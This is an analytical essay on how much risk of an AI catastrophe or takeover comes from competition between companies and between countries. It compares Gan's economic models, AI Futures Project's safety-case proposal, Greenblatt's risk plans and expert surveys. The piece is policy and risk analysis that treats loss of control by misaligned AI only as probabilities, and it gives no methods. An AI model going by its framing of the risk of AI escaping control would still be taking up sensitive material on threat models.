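Neither a lead nor an agreement would solve alignment, so their value depends on how long a solution takes. If researchers needed five more years, a seven-month lead would cover about 12% of that time, while an agreement could cover all five years if it held. If they needed six months, the lead might be enough, and governments might still be negotiating the agreement when the researchers finished. If no method of control existed, a lead would determine only which country built the uncontrollable system, and an agreement would have to last forever.

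## How much of the risk comes from rivalry, and how much from the technology?

Any estimate of how much danger rivalry adds depends on how fast safety knowledge grows when developers have more time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes an explicit assumption about this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan compares three companies racing each other to the same three under a common rule, to find out what makes the racing companies go faster. Most of the inputs are assumptions or targets taken from someone else's scenario, so the exact-looking results are less certain than they look.

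### How speed adds danger and knowledge reduces it

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up research, so progress accelerates. A company that uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety reaches the end of the period in 18 months. It covers the first half of the capability scale in about 15 months and the second half in only three.

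A catastrophe in the model is a loss of control or another catastrophic failure, which Gan attributes to misalignment. At any moment, the hazard is:

hazard = (danger of the current capability + danger per step × speed) × *e*⁻ˢ

The first term covers the danger of having a capable system in use, which lasts as long as the system does. The second covers the danger of training a stronger system with unknown properties, which disappears during a pause. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been without that year (*e*^−1.03 ≈ 0.36).

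The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, where *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period. For the racing companies, *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which they cross in their last three months. Slowing down helps mainly because the companies know more by the time they reach that half.

Spending less on research delays a company less than one might expect, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If a company cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, its takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. A long delay therefore requires very deep cuts, as the table shows.

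| What the three companies do | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the racing risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | – |
| One slows to 0.06%, and the other two respond | 35% at the other two | – | 57% | 24% |
| All follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 37% |
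| All follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 92% |

The attributable fraction, in the last column, ranges from 24% to 92% depending on what replaces the race. Attributing 92% of the danger to competition means assuming that companies could almost stop capability research and take nearly six years over work they could finish in a year and a half.

The number of companies matters as well. With two racing companies the risk is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%.

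### Two reasons for companies to hurry

Gan traces the race to two motives. The first is a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The second is that each company neglects harm to the others, which economists call an externality. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three, but a company that speeds up counts only the added danger to itself, which is a third of the added danger to the industry.

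The two motives determine how much safety a company must gain before it accepts another month of delay. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of a company's expected value, because companies prefer profits sooner, and another 2.5% because it improves the odds of winning the prize. Adding 0.01 to *H* reduces the chance of survival by about 1%, so the gain from speed and the loss of safety are easy to compare:

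- A company that counted all the harm from its own research would accept a month's delay if it reduced *H* by at least 0.0025 + 0.025 = 0.0275.
- A company that counts only a third of the harm needs three times as much, or 0.0825.
- Without the contest, a company that counts a third of the harm needs 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075.
- Under a common rule, the prize goes to one of the companies whatever the pace and the rule counts all the harm, so 0.0025 is enough.

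A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month of its time as the common rule does. Each set of motives leads to a different pace:

| Motives that remain | Reduction in *H* needed for a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglect | 0.0825 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 33% |
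| Neglect only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 5.8% |

### Why the order of removal matters

Removing both motives, the contest and the neglect, reduces the risk from 75% to 5.8%, a fall of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that fall depends on which motive is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the risk drops to 12%, and the contest accounts for 91% of the total reduction. If the neglect is removed first, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest then provides the other 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

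The order in which the motives are removed matters because neglect multiplies the effect of the contest. The prize is worth 2.5% a month to a company that counts all the harm, but it has three times as much influence on a company that ignores two thirds of it. Whichever motive is removed first is therefore also credited with the effect of the multiplication. Averaging over the possible orders is a reasonable convention, but no observation could show that it gives the true share.

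When Gan lowers the racing risk from 75% to 25%, the contest explains less:

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

This happens because Gan infers how strongly companies want the prize rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, then works out how tempting the prize must be for them to do so. If the danger is smaller, a less tempting prize is enough to explain the same choice.

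A policy that made every company immediately publish everything it learned about making AI more capable would remove both motives. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, since that research would advance every company's models. In the model, companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and Gan leaves out the foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

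### What the 65% leaves out

Both motives exist only because there are several companies, so together they make up the effect of competition. The baseline risk is the 5.8% that remains under the common rule. The average is therefore not a split between 65% rivalry and 35% technology.

A small extension of the model shows how little we can learn about the technology from the 65%. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of catastrophe that no research or delay could remove. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, this added risk does not change how the companies behave. The total risk becomes 87.5% in a race and 53% under the common rule. The contest still explains 65% of the difference, but the common rule now averts only 40% of the total risk instead of 92%. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept Gan's account of why companies hurry and still think that the race hardly matters.

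The common rule maximises the combined value of the three companies but leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, so it is not quite an ideal policy either. A rule for the public would have to include those losses, as well as what people lose by waiting for useful AI.

### How far the assumptions carry the result

The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers the figure "for the sake of example" and writes that it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment will be. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range.

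The estimate of the contest's strength has an even weaker basis. In the model, impatience and neglect alone would make companies accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.0075, and any further reluctance to delay is attributed to desire for the prize. Real companies may also hurry because their founders are ambitious, because they trust their own AI more than anyone else's, or because they fear China. The model would attribute all of these motives to the contest. If the prize were half as sensitive to speed as Gan estimates, the racing risk would be 49%.

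The calculation fails if the racing risk is below about 12%. Companies facing so little danger would devote more than half their computing power to capability research even without a prize to win, so the contest would not be needed to explain that choice. The contest's strength also can't be estimated if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and Gan reports that some of AI Futures Project's median forecasts are as short as nine. If the contest's strength is held fixed instead, the contest's average share stays at 65 or 66% for takeoffs of nine to 36 months.

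The assumption that safety knowledge grows with time matters most for dividing the risk between rivalry and the technology. At racing speed, an extra month of delay reduces *H* by about 0.108 because the companies know more, and raises it by about 0.026 because they spend longer with dangerous systems. Without that growth in knowledge, delay would only raise *H* and make a catastrophe more likely, so the companies would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

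Gan set the rate at which safety knowledge grows so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% also comes from AI Futures Project, which gave it as the risk under a system of regulation, not a pause. Gan then assumed that knowledge would grow at the same rate throughout the takeoff. After 69 months, the hazard at any level of capability is less than 0.3% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. The low baseline therefore depends on extending a rough judgement about one year to almost six years. Learning might instead slow down once researchers have solved the easy problems, or speed up with help from better AI.

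More productive safety research would reduce the risk only a little, because companies would use some of the added safety to go faster. In the model, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they respond by using 61% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%.

### Rivalry between countries

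The players in this model are companies under one government, so ending their competition would not end the rivalry between the United States and China. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), extends the model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does some research of its own, but at first it gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up.

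| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months, and the follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 47% for companies under a 12-month limit, because that limit slows research throughout, while a pause stops it completely for a time.

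In the table, a full-speed takeoff in the leading country alone carries a 75% risk, so a racing follower adds only 5 points through its own accidents. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the follower's cooperation reduces the risk by just 2 points, because a follower that keeps going has barely caught up when the pause ends. On these numbers, a foreign rival is dangerous mainly because it makes the leader afraid to pause at all, or to pause for longer than a year.

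However, the results depend heavily on what happens after the first country completes its takeoff. In the table, the danger then ends everywhere, for example because that country uses its AI to protect the world from the other's. If the follower instead continues and completes its takeoff too, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%. Most of the agreement's benefit disappears because the follower eventually goes through the dangerous period with less safety knowledge.

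A pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Each side therefore has less time to detect cheating and respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

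Gan admits having no evidence to guide the values that the example places on survival and on control of AI. The example also assumes that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless they monitor each other, so it cannot show whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

Neither paper divides the risk between companies and states, but the figures for companies allow a rough estimate. It assumes that fear of a foreign rival is what limits the common rule to 12 months of delay. If the companies stop competing first, the risk falls from 75% to 47%, and removing the foreign rival then reduces it to 5.8%. If the foreign rival disappears first, the risk stays at 75% because the companies are still racing one another at full speed, and ending their competition then produces the whole reduction. Averaged over both orders, competition between companies accounts for about 70%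 of the reduction and rivalry between states for about 30%.

This split has all the model's weaknesses, plus the further weakness of assuming that fear of China never makes companies hurry. Still, it shows why the two kinds of rivalry are hard to rank. A foreign rival may have no effect on companies that would race anyway, yet be the main obstacle once those companies are ready to slow down together.

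### Estimates based on judgement

AI Futures Project proposes a system of "safety cases". Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much danger each company will create over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% under this system, with the United States staying ahead of China. The system would therefore cut the risk by about 47%. The remaining 40% may still include some risk from rivalry, because China might still be racing.

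The group converts the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months this adds up to a 42% risk, which is close to the original 40%. But the system is meant to prolong the takeoff, and over 30 months the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. Staying at 40% would then require a monthly limit of about 0.6% for each company. AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

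Gan's work on countries implies that if the follower races, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's own AI safer but raises the risk for the world as a whole. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, which AI Futures Project also recommends, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up when AI is most dangerous. AI Futures Project would probably answer that the United States could speed up again if China came too close.

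Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, estimates the risk of an AI takeover under different amounts of political will. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans, A to E, each needing less support from governments and companies than the one before. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power for safety work, and in Plan E almost nobody works on safety. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

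The estimates that compare two situations can be set side by side:

| Estimate | Higher risk | Lower risk | Share averted | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, three companies | 75% | 5.8% | 92% | A common rule with no limit on delay |
| Gan, two countries | 80% | 27% | 66% | A 12-month pause by both |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 40% | 47% | Limits on risk in the United States |
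| Greenblatt | 75% | 7% | 91% | The most political will instead of almost no safety work |

Gan took the 75% figure from AI Futures Project, and the 80% builds on it, so the repeated 75% doesn't show that several people reached it independently. AI Futures Project compares the risks of a "Plan C+" and a "Plan D", labels much like Greenblatt's, so its estimate and Greenblatt's may also share an origin.

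Greenblatt's range is the widest of the judgements, but it does not isolate the effect of rivalry. More political will could bring more money, staff and time, as well as better cooperation between countries. Even a company with no competitors could lack the will to work on safety because its leaders did not believe in the danger. The range does show that Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. He expects a 7% risk under the best plan, so he thinks people can control very capable AI if they try hard enough.

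### What surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers give much lower numbers. Gan cites a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe were 5 to 10%. In 2022, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

Some of this gap exists because the questions differ. Gan's 75% and 25% apply only if a full-speed takeoff happens, while the survey also covers futures in which AI develops slowly or never becomes so capable. If a full-speed takeoff had a 40% chance and every other future were safe, a 25% risk during takeoff would be a 10% risk overall. A researcher who gives the survey's median answer could therefore accept Gan's 25%, but would find the 75% hard to accept.

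The survey covers causes only slightly. In one version of its question, the median estimate for human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general was 5%. In another, which specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The difference suggests that the wording affects people's answers about as much as their beliefs do. Neither version covered how much the risk would change if companies or countries stopped racing.

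Rendall and colleagues cite the same survey for its forecasts of timing. Its 2,778 participants gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. An acceleration driven by AI itself would leave less time for safety work even if nobody were racing. But companies would still have to decide to let AI do the research, and competition would affect that decision.

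In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why people disagree about the risk. It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Explaining their disagreement is different from explaining what would cause a catastrophe, because two people might disagree about the total risk but agree that a race would double it.

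Researchers could survey people on how likely loss of control is if the present competition continues, and how likely it is if developers build equally capable AI under common rules and without hurry. The difference between a participant's two answers is the risk they attribute to rivalry. The researchers would have to specify how much delay the common rules allow, and ask separately about competition between companies and competition between states.

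### The missing estimate for political division

None of these models and surveys gives a separate figure for political division within a country. Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker, and AI Futures Project assumes for most of its proposal that the US government will enforce the rules. Greenblatt comes closest, because party conflict is one reason a government might lack the will to act. But a government could also lack the will because both parties want to win a race, or because neither believes the warnings.

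His figures can at least show what an estimate would require. Suppose, to simplify, that the United States ends up with either the best plan, with a 7% risk, or the worst, with a 75% risk. If a divided country has a 20% chance of getting the best plan, its risk is 61.4%. If agreement between the parties raised that chance to 30%, the risk would fall to 54.6%, so division would add about 7 percentage points.

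The two probabilities of getting the best plan are invented. Existing research on polarization measures its effects on votes, treaties and foreign trust, but not how much more likely a united country would be to choose strong safeguards. A country united around winning the race might even be less likely to choose them.
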